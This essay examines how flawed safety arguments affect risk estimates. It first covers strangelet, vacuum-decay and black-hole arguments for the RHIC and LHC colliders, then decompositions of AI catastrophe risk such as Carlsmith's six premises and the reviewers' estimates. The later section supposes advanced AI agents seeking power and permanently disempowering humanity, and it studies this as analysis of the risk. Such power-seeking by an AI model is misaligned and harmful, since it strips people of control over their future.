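A particle collider collides two beams of particles moving at nearly the speed of light so that physicists can study the debris. Two of these machines have raised fears that they could destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory has collided gold nuclei since 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, started up in 2008 and collides protons and sometimes lead nuclei. Physicists have published safety arguments for both, and critics have found gaps in several of them.

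The public dispute began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about black holes at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that strangelets were a more interesting worry, and compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He called a disaster "not plausible", but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), by the law professor Eric Johnson, his comments brought a surge of media inquiries. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. They published their findings in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues).

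### The three feared events

The most far-reaching fear is vacuum decay. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in several states, much as water can be liquid or ice. Some have speculated that our space is not in its lowest-energy state and that a violent enough disturbance could tip a small region of it into a lower one. That region would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

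The second fear concerns strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, called up and down, and strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark. Theorists have suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. The larger lump would capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram. In the end it might leave a ball with the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres. A positive strangelet in solid matter would gather electrons around it and behave like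 an unusual atom.

The third fear is that a collision could pack enough energy into a small enough space to form a microscopic black hole. Most physicists expect such a hole to evaporate at once, but one that lasted could settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow it.

### Cosmic rays as a natural experiment

Cosmic rays are fast-moving protons and heavier nuclei that travel through space. For billions of years they have struck the Moon, the stars and one another, often with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, we should see the results. The number of harmless natural collisions therefore puts an upper limit on the risk from a single collision.

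Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument against vacuum decay in 1983. In the update by Jaffe and colleagues, iron nuclei have collided at RHIC's energy about 10⁴⁷ times in the part of the universe from which light has had time to reach us. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If fewer than one natural collision in 10⁴⁷ triggers a decay, the risk over RHIC's lifetime is below

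2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Gold nuclei are much rarer than iron nuclei among cosmic rays, so counting only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. This is still extremely small.

The limit for strangelets is harder to obtain. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. But a collider's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out slowly and survive, whereas one made by a cosmic ray hitting the stationary Moon might fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up when it hit other nuclei. If strangelets only form at rest relative to the colliding pair, the Moon's survival is not evidence that RHIC is safe.

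### The supernova bound

Dar and colleagues avoided this loophole by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. In their calculation, q is the chance that one collision like RHIC's makes a slow, dangerous strangelet.

1. Over ten billion years, collisions between heavy cosmic rays would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ q strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
2. The gas that forms a star like the Sun comes from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so a new star would contain about 10¹⁶ q strangelets.
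3. A galaxy has about 25 billion stars. If they last ten billion years, about 2.5 die each year, and strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ q of them.
4. Each of these stars would explode like a supernova. Astronomers count fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a galaxy, and Dar and colleagues thought that another 2.5 could not have gone unnoticed.
5. So 2.5 × 10¹⁶ q is below 0.0025 a year, which makes q less than 10⁻¹⁹.
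6. RHIC makes about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the annual risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁹, or two in a billion.

This argument has about 30 steps, so the illustrative error rate of Ord and colleagues gives a probability e of about 0.3% that it is wrong. That is 1.5 million times the annual bound of two in a billion. For ef to be no larger than that bound, f, the risk if the argument is wrong, would have to be below about one in 1.5 million.

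In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and found ways in which the bound could fail. A strangelet might last long enough to settle in the Earth but decay long before a cloud of gas became a star. It might become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the main gas in space, yet grow when it met heavier nuclei on Earth. Or the recoil from its own radioactive decays might speed it up until it broke apart in a collision. Kent also noted that if only collisions between two gold-like nuclei make strangelets, the Moon argument fails without any odd assumption about speeds, because such collisions are too rare on the Moon. He also considered positively charged strangelets, which could be dangerous if someone carried contaminated laboratory material into the Sun, where gravity would press nuclei together despite their charges.

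None of these loopholes affects the theoretical case against strangelets, as Kent himself stressed. For a disaster at RHIC, according to Jaffe and colleagues, four things must all be true:

- strange matter is stable in bulk;
- lumps small enough for a collision to make last long enough to do harm;
- the stable form has a negative charge;
- collisions between heavy nuclei can produce such lumps.

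They thought each was unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to believe the third or, especially, the fourth. A collision is far too hot for a strangelet to survive, and they compared making one there to making an ice cube in a furnace. Using one model of how particles clump together after a collision, they calculated that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions.

### The Brookhaven report and its revision

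Jaffe and colleagues published two versions of their report. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, compared the limits they derived from the Moon's survival, all for ten years of running:

| Natural collisions taken to resemble RHIC's | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion |
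| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in a million |

For gold-like nuclei on iron at RHIC's energy, the revised report gives no useful limit. The first version described the limits of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that nobody would reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth. The authors then withdrew that language, improved their calculation tenfold, and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. They also admitted that no purely empirical limit for strangelets was fully satisfactory, and now relied on theory. According to Kent, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version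 in April 2003.

Dar and colleagues also misinterpreted their own result when they concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At their limit of two in a billion a year, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. Kent multiplied the limits by a world population of six billion to get upper limits on expected deaths. For ten years of running, the result is up to 120 expected deaths under Dar and colleagues' limit and up to 60,000 under the revised Brookhaven limit of one in 100,000.

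These figures are upper limits. They rest on not having seen something we would expect to see if the risk were large, so the true risk could be anywhere below them. In the formula, an upper limit on p limits only (1 − e)p, and ef still has to be added. So Kent's 120 deaths may be far too high an estimate if the argument is sound, or far too low if it is flawed.

### The evidence only survivors can see

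Any argument from our own survival has a different gap. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that observers can only live in places that have escaped destruction. If the laws of nature destroyed 999 of a thousand planets like the Earth before anyone evolved on them, the inhabitants of the last planet would still look back on billions of quiet years, as we do, and would be wrong to conclude that catastrophes are rare.

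To avoid this bias, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead of its survival. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. They used the ages of planets to derive a limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years, at 99.9% confidence. They then combined this with the Brookhaven analysis to put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. This amounts to taking the accelerator risk to be at most a thousandth of the natural risk.

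Ord and colleagues treat this as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument, which went unnoticed while RHIC ran for five years. It is the best evidence in the collider case that e is not negligible. The flaw affects the vacuum limit most, since no one could be alive to observe a vacuum decay in their own past. It partly affects the Moon limit, because a Moon that turned into strange matter would release enough energy to end life on Earth. It hardly affects the supernova limit, since people on Earth could watch distant stars explode. Tegmark and Bostrom later corrected the flaw, and their limit was 2,000 times lower than that of Dar and colleagues, so the flaw did not turn out to hide a danger.

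*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* claims that the correction itself contains a fundamental error. Suppose that catastrophes destroy half of all planets every billion years, and that observers need 4.5 billion years to evolve. A planet then has about a 4% chance of lasting long enough, whether it formed early or late. The catastrophe rate therefore doesn't affect the share of observers on late planets, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's age. Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning would work if catastrophes could also stop planets from forming, at the same rate since the Big Bang. That may hold for vacuum decay, which would leave nothing for a planet to form from, but it is much less natural for strangelets. Anyone who relies on the one-in-a-trillion figure needs an e for this argument too.

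### Black holes and three layers of defence

The safety argument about black holes changed several times in a decade. In their report on RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues calculated how close a collision would come to forming a black hole, on a scale where one forms at 1. The result for RHIC was about 10⁻²². A similar measure for quantum effects came to 10⁻³⁴, and they called values near 1 a "pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that if space has extra, hidden dimensions, gravity could be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to make black holes. The earlier calculation may well have been adequate for RHIC, which runs at much lower energy than the LHC, but it could not assure the safety of future colliders.

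According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a CERN group replied in 2003 that any such holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but no one has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work. The result was a 2008 paper by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. It does not depend on evaporation alone. Its three arguments form a sequence, and each one matters only if those before it fail:

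| Argument | Why the Earth is safe | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation | Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay almost at once | Always |
| Charge | A lasting hole would probably keep its electric charge, so the Earth and other bodies would already have captured similar holes made by cosmic rays | If holes do not evaporate |
| Growth | A neutral hole would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see | If holes do not evaporate and can also lose their charge |

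The middle argument depends on cosmic-ray products moving faster than collider products. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, while a slower one made by a collider might stay. Therefore, only neutral black holes could be harmless when made by cosmic rays but dangerous when made at the LHC.

The last argument takes up most of the paper. If the hidden dimensions matter only at distances below about 20 billionths of a metre, a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it. Some other cases could be much quicker, and with a single extra dimension the Earth might last only 300,000 years. Such black holes would also grow quickly inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast neutral ones. Yet astronomers observe white dwarfs far older than this growth would allow. In a talk, Mangano said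 that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived is below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure applies only if the account of cosmic rays and white dwarfs is right.

Layered arguments like these can reduce e a great deal. If a reader gives the evaporation argument a 1% chance of being flawed, and each of the other two a 10% chance of failing if the ones before it have failed, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If the evaporation argument also had a 10% chance of being flawed, the probability would be one in 1,000. The same two physicists wrote both of the later arguments and used related models of gravity, so these arguments probably share some blind spots, and the conditional chances could be higher than 10%.

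The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued in 2008 that the danger could not be ruled out. Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of his points before the LHC started.

### CERN's conclusion

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from such black holes. CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group, five physicists from its own theory division, relied on their paper and wrote that the holes "present no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee went further and said the group's report provided proof of safety, but none of the three published a probability.

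According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, this was partly deliberate. CERN's chief scientist told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that staff had instructions to say the probability was zero, not very small. When a colleague told the CERN theorist John Ellis that he had been wise to avoid the word "probability" in a safety talk, Ellis agreed. Ellis also said he had persuaded Rees, who had spoken of a risk of at most one in 50 million, to state that he had never estimated the risk and didn't believe there was any. In 2010 Ellis called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter.

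If the model's risk estimate is zero, the mixed estimate for the LHC is ef. Ellis's remark is a reason for a higher e, because people check reasoning less carefully when they already expect its conclusion. It is not a reason to think the LHC is dangerous, since he may have expected the answer because he understood the physics.

### How small the fallback would have to be

Ord and colleagues asked what f would have to be for the LHC to be worth running. They counted only the 6.5 billion people then alive, although they thought the loss of all future generations might matter more. For illustration, they set the limit at 1,000 expected deaths. Then

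6.5 × 10⁹ × m ≤ 1,000, so m ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

and since ef can't be larger than m, ef must also be at most 1.5 in 10 million. They thought e was likely to be above one in 1,000, but granted one in 10,000 for the sake of argument. That gives

f ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴ = 0.15%

If e is one in 1,000, f can be at most 0.015%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to put f below 0.15% without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

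Other people have set very different limits. Kent recounts an interview, published in 1959, in which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up. Kent applied the standard for protecting the public from radiation to colliders, and concluded that it would require a catastrophe risk of no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without counting future lives.

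| Limit on the risk | Largest f if e is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Compton's reported three in a million | 3% |
| 1,000 expected deaths | 0.15% |
| Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 1 in 100 billion, per year |

No one could defend a fallback estimate of one in 100 billion on present evidence. Meeting Kent's standard therefore requires either making e, the chance that the safety argument is wrong, smaller than any single argument can make it, or having independent arguments whose chances of failure multiply to a tiny number.

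### Is the fallback really that uncertain?

For strangelets, there is a substantive argument that f is small. If the model is the cosmic-ray argument alone and that argument is flawed, a catastrophe still requires all four conditions that Jaffe and colleagues listed. A reader who gives each condition a 20% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets an f of 0.16%, almost exactly the limit. A reader who gives the first two 10% each and the last two 1% each gets one in a million. Even with e at 0.3%, the risk is then three in a billion, or about 20 expected deaths. Jaffe and colleagues point out that the special assumptions needed to escape the cosmic-ray limits would not make a strangelet more likely to form, which supports keeping the same chances for the four conditions after learning that the limits are flawed.

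The reader can use the theoretical arguments to lower e or f, but not both. Ord and colleagues mean e to cover the whole safety case, including those arguments. The case is then flawed only if the cosmic-ray argument and the theory both fail, so e should be smaller. But the reader can't use the theory again to lower f, and she then has little to base f on, as they say. Either way, the total is the chance that the cosmic-ray argument fails, times the chance that the theory also fails given that, times the chance of disaster if both fail. The disagreement is about the middle factor, which depends on how independent the two arguments are.

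The two arguments are not completely independent, since both use ideas about how quarks behave. Jaffe and colleagues accept that quark theory can't be used to predict complicated effects precisely, and say that a cautious person should trust it only when it gives a margin of many orders of magnitude. The black-hole dispute is another reason for caution, because theorists found a way colliders could make black holes only two years after an estimate had put them out of reach by 22 orders of magnitude. For a disaster to happen, though, the holes would still have to last, lose their charge and grow quickly, without such holes having destroyed any visible stars.

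Physicists have also objected to the demand for a worst case. Jaffe and colleagues write that no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics, and that it is reasonable to assume the laws of nature won't break down in bizarre ways in conditions only slightly different from familiar ones. Dar and colleagues consider one bizarre case, in which strangelets are stable only up to the mass of the Earth and so would destroy planets but leave stars shining. That would require the constants of the underlying theory to be fixed to about one part in 10⁴⁹, which they treat as a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁹. This probability depends on the assumption that no values of the constants are favoured in advance, but a reader who doubts that assumption can raise the probability by many orders of magnitude and still be far below 0.15%.

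A weaker reply compares the danger to quantum accidents. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed said there was a minuscule probability that the LHC might make dragons that would eat us. Such chances exist for everything, so they cancel out of a decision, as the danger of dropping a pencil does. But critics of the LHC had described a particular mechanism, so *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* rightly calls the dragons a straw man.

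Given the evidence from theory and the stars, one in a million seems a more defensible fallback for strangelets than 0.15%. For black holes there is less evidence to use once all three layers have failed, so a reader may reasonably stay closer to 0.15%. With e at one in 10,000, a fallback that high would put the risk near the limit of 1,000 expected deaths. How much reassurance we can take from the stars then depends mostly on how likely the growth argument is to fail if the other two have failed, which Giddings and Mangano did not estimate.

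### What a court could do

Courts can stop activities that endanger human life, and people have asked them to stop the LHC. A judge in Hawaii dismissed one suit in 2008 because the court had no jurisdiction, and CERN has immunity from legal process in its host countries. Johnson (2009) reports in *The Black Hole Case* that no suit had reached a decision on the merits.

A judge who reached the merits of a collider case would find little help in the usual methods. A court can decide whether to grant an injunction, an order that stops an activity, by weighing the harm multiplied by its probability against the cost of stopping. When the harm is the end of the world, almost any probability above zero would justify an injunction. A US appeals court declared in 1946 that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds", which taken literally would forbid nearly everything. In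 1997 a judge did compare the numbers when opponents tried to stop the launch of the Cassini space probe, which carried plutonium, and he allowed the launch. But the judge in a collider case would have to rely on expert witnesses, and independent ones may be hard to find, since CERN claims that half of the world's particle physicists come to it for their research.

Johnson suggests that courts should judge the people and the process behind a safety assessment instead of its physics. They would look for weak theoretical foundations, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias or outside influence. He also suggests comparing what experts say about their own experiment with what they say elsewhere. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall has written that the probability of dangerous black holes at the LHC is so small that we can ignore it. But when writing about the financial crisis,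 she urged attention to unlikely events and warned that any risk assessment is only as good as its assumptions, and she acknowledged the tension between these positions.

These are all ways of estimating e. Weak foundations make it more likely that the theory is inadequate, and faulty work makes it more likely that the picture of the case or the calculations are wrong. Neglect and bias make it more likely that such mistakes survive checking. The method gives a court hardly any guidance on f. A judge who found that CERN's reviewers were biased, and raised e from one in 10,000 to one in 100, would still need to know whether the chance of disaster given a flawed report is one in 100 or one in a million. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the first would mean 650,000 expected deaths and the second 65. The judge would have to ask physicists, preferably ones who had attacked the safety case, as Kent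 recommends.

### What years of running show

The LHC ran at up to 8 trillion electronvolts (TeV) in its first years and at 13 TeV from 2015. In September 2008, soon after it started, a faulty electrical connection tore magnets from their bolts, damaged 53 of them and released six tonnes of helium. The accident is evidence about engineering errors at CERN, but it gives no evidence about the risk from black holes or strangelets.

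The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence that colliders are safe, for three reasons. First, if the catastrophe were immediate, nobody would be left to record it, so Tegmark and Bostrom's point applies again. Second, even setting that aside, survival was likely whether or not the safety case was flawed. With e at one in 10,000 and f at 0.15%, the years without a catastrophe lower e only to 0.9985 in 10,000. Third, a slow catastrophe would not yet be visible. A black hole that needs 300,000 years to consume the Earth could have formed in 2010 without anyone noticing.

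Physicists now have better evidence from the experiments themselves, because they have looked for microscopic black holes in the LHC's collisions and found none. This makes the theories in which the machine could produce them less likely. However, physicists have mostly looked for the spray of particles from an evaporating hole, and a hole that didn't evaporate would leave a different and less obvious trace. The results are therefore stronger evidence about whether the LHC makes black holes than about whether one would be harmless.

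At higher energies, the strength of the cosmic-ray evidence depends on which catastrophe is considered. Hut and Rees found that protons in the observable universe have often collided at more than 10⁸ TeV. CERN has studied a successor to the LHC that would reach about 100 TeV, a millionth of that energy. Apart from the survivors' bias, the argument against vacuum decay therefore covers that machine almost as well as it covers RHIC.

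Dar and colleagues' upper limit on the strangelet risk rises with the 3.2 power of the beam energy, because cosmic rays are scarcer at higher energies. Lead nuclei at the LHC's design energy carry about 30 times the energy of RHIC's gold nuclei, which makes the limit about 50,000 times weaker. Two in a billion a year becomes about one in 10,000. Dar and colleagues recommended better limits or more theory for the LHC, and noted that the limit improves by a factor of about 10¹¹ if iron nuclei are as good as lead at making strangelets. For a machine with seven times the LHC's energy and as many heavy-ion collisions a year, the unimproved limit would be about one in 20, which is too weak to be reassuring.

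In nearly all the models that Jaffe and colleagues examined, however, strangelets become harder to make at higher energies, because the collisions are hotter and the debris flies apart faster. A safety case for heavy ions at higher energies would therefore rely less on counting natural collisions and more on those models, so its e would depend mostly on how far physicists can trust them.

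## How an AI catastrophe decomposition can be flawed

Collider safety arguments give estimates so small that almost any doubt raises them. Estimates of AI catastrophe run from well below 1% to more than 70%, so doubt can move them in either direction. Some flaws in a decomposition make its product too low and others make it too high, so a reader who suspects a flaw also has to ask whether it raises or lowers the estimate.

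### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His X is an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems seeking power over people in ways nobody intended. An existential catastrophe drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be, and extinction is the clearest example. The systems Carlsmith had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science and military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having more power. We call these systems advanced agents. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

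| Premise | Probability | Main reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced agents become possible and affordable to build | 65% | AI progress may be slower than he expects |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Useful work may not require planning and an understanding of power |
| 3. Safe agents are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training may remove the danger, or testing may reveal it |
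| 4. Some agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may prompt people to act first |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may contain the failures |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future the AI systems create might be a good one |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. He called his figures unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he gave the premises low and then high probabilities, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A product of six numbers can easily vary this much. If all six premises had the same probability, the product would be about 1% at 46% each, 5% at 61% and 40% at 86%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

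These figures cover only misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith left out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and cases in which misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power. Both are scope gaps, so an estimate of the total risk from AI has to add the risk from these cases.

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review Carlsmith's report and published their probabilities beside his. The reviewers included the forecaster Eli Lifland, the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers catastrophe very likely. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* is Soares's review, with replies by Carlsmith.

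| | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 30% | 65% | 65% | 77% | 85% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safety is hard | 15% | 40% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Great damage | 50% | 65% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Loss of power | 30% | 40% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Product | 0.4% | 5% | 30% | 44% | 69% |
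| Overall estimate | 0.4% | 5% | 30% | 65% | over 77% |

Soares's product is 13 times Carlsmith's. Premises 3 and 5 alone account for a factor of about five. They concern how hard it is to make agents safe and whether people can contain the failures. Most of the gap is therefore a disagreement about AI and governments, and fixing the argument's structure would not settle it.

### A five-stage estimate from 2025

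The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a newer decomposition in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the 2025 book that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He listed five ways this might not happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

| Way out | Works | Does not work |
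|---|---|---|
| We never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| After a near miss, we shut them down | 60% | 40% |
| They are unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the right-hand column gives 2.6%, about half of Carlsmith's figure, but Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while the blogger's extends to the very distant future. A better comparison assumes that people are able to build such systems and have a reason to. Carlsmith's last four premises then multiply to 9.9%, and the blogger's last four stages to 2.9%.

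The blogger also put about 8% on AI causing extinction or permanent loss of human power in other ways, such as misuse. If the 8% and the 2.6% don't overlap, the total is about 10.6%, and most of it comes from outside the decomposition.

Max Harms, who does alignment research at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. His main complaint about the structure was that the blogger had committed what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes an estimate too low in three ways. People don't change their later probabilities enough when they suppose that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. And they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost any event look improbable.

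### Routes that skip a step

Multiplying the premises gives the probability that X happens with every premise true. X can also happen when one of them is false. The full expression is

P(X) = P(X and all premises true) + P(some premise false) × P(X | some premise false)

A decomposition that leaves out the second term makes the mistake that Peijnenburg and Atkinson found in reconstructions of Hume's regress. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith acknowledges this omission, calling his products lower bounds and naming some routes to catastrophe that they miss. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if deploying it never looked attractive. People might build advanced agents out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Systems that fall short of his definition might seek power anyway.

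Carlsmith considered adding a point or two to his estimate for catastrophes that happen even though one of his premises is false. He gave a 94.9% probability that at least one premise is false, so the addition implies a 1% to 2% chance of catastrophe in those cases. That chance would have to be 5.4% for these missing routes to double his estimate. He told Soares that he didn't think they made up anywhere near half of the risk, because practically every story of a takeover includes strong incentives and a hard safety problem. Soares thought they added more risk, mostly through accidental deployment and surprising violations of some clause in the premises. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% is 21 points above the product of his premise probabilities. If missing routes explain the whole gap, his estimates imply a 38% chance of catastrophe when at least one premise is false.

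The model is flawed if it treats a step as necessary when X could quite easily happen without it. A false premise does not by itself make the model flawed, because the product already allows for that possibility, as Carlsmith's does by giving his first premise a 35% chance of being false. Someone who counts every doubt about a premise towards the flaw probability e is therefore counting most of those doubts twice.

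How much of the risk a decomposition misses depends on how its premises are worded. Carlsmith's fifth premise, that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power, is part of almost any version of the catastrophe. An event that severe would easily satisfy his fourth premise, a trillion dollars of damage. His third premise is more likely to exclude a real catastrophe, because it requires safe systems to be harder to build than unsafe ones. As he pointed out, safety could turn out to be easy and people could still get it wrong.

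### Later steps that ignore the earlier ones

The standard example of the fallacy is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Assuming a 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination.

One success doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance do happen. The trouble is that someone who gets through three stages is probably a stronger candidate than he looked at the start. Suppose (with invented figures) that a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong, in which case he passes each stage with 90% probability, and an 80% chance of being weak, in which case he passes each with 40%. His chance at the first stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%. But weak candidates drop out faster, so the chance rises with every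 stage he survives:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing, given the earlier stages | 50% | 58% | 68% | 77% | 83% | 87% |

The six chances multiply to 11%, seven times what a steady 50% gives.

Soares thinks that if the future of AI passes through the first stages that someone named in advance, some underlying force probably connects all the stages, which makes the later ones much more likely. He assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument, or 77% in all. His quick answers to the six-premise version gave 69%. He took the gap as a sign that he had not updated enough when there were more steps.

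Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many separate things to happen. The chance that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, all by next New Year's Day, should be tiny. If one underlying factor drives several steps, he would make it a separate premise, such as "Trump is a really effective campaigner" in the Trump case. He saw a few candidates for AI, including a very fast takeoff in capabilities and a generally incompetent response from the world. But he couldn't see why the technical difficulty of making AI safe should depend on when advanced AI arrives or on how well governments behave. The best link he could find was that one person's general picture of AI, such as Yudkowsky's, might be right.

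The probabilities in a decomposition describe what somebody believes, so a shared reason for being wrong connects the steps as firmly as a shared physical cause. The reviewers' answers show this pattern. Among the eleven who gave figures for both premise 3 and premise 5, the correlation between the two is about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Those who think safety is hard mostly also think that humanity would lose the struggle afterwards.

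Ten reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 7.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's answers and then averaging the ten products gives 17%. The second method is right if one of the ten is roughly correct and we don't know which. Averaging first treats the group as one moderate reviewer, which ignores the possibility that the pessimistic answers are all true together. Ten reviewers are too few, and Open Philanthropy chose them too deliberately, for 17% to count as a measurement of the risk, but the gap between the results illustrates how much the order of operations can matter.

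Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and said he had not committed it, since he had conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. He thought a candidate who passes three of Silver's stages will very likely pass them all, whereas misaligned AI that gave no warning is still far from certain to kill everyone. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply at all.

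Harms answered that telling oneself that a figure is conditional doesn't make it so. This matters most for the second and third stages. The blogger expected sophisticated methods to work partly because we can direct an AI's drives by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good behaviour. But the third stage only arises if training of that kind has already failed. Suppose safety is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that ordinary training and sophisticated methods each have a 95% chance of working if it is easy and 45% if it is hard. Ordinary training then works 70% of the time, as the blogger thinks. If it fails, the odds are eleven to one that safety is hard, and sophisticated methods work only 49% of the time. Replacing his second 70% with 49% raises his estimate from 2.6% to 4.4%.

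He could reply that he had already taken the failure into account when he gave 70%. Nobody else can check this, but he could do so by imagining the failure in detail and asking whether he would still bet on the next method at better than two to one.

### Middling answers and the number of steps

People who want to look reasonable avoid extreme probabilities such as 3% or 97%. Soares worked out that if they assign about 50% to each of n steps, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that the probabilities in Carlsmith's report mostly reflected the method.

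Carlsmith's own figures are some evidence against a habit of answering near 50% for every premise. His three-premise version has probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The typical premise has a probability of about 61% in the long version and about 36% in the short one. If he had answered near 50% out of habit, the typical probability would have stayed about the same and the short version's product would have been higher. But this isn't an independent check, because he deliberately made the versions agree. A better test would be to give the long version to some people and the short one to others, and see whether their answers differ.

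His second reply was that merging premises can hide how much an argument requires, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He thought three steps was close to the minimum, because "advanced AI will arrive", "making it safe is hard" and "we will fail and lose control" are separate claims, and reasonable people have separate doubts about each.

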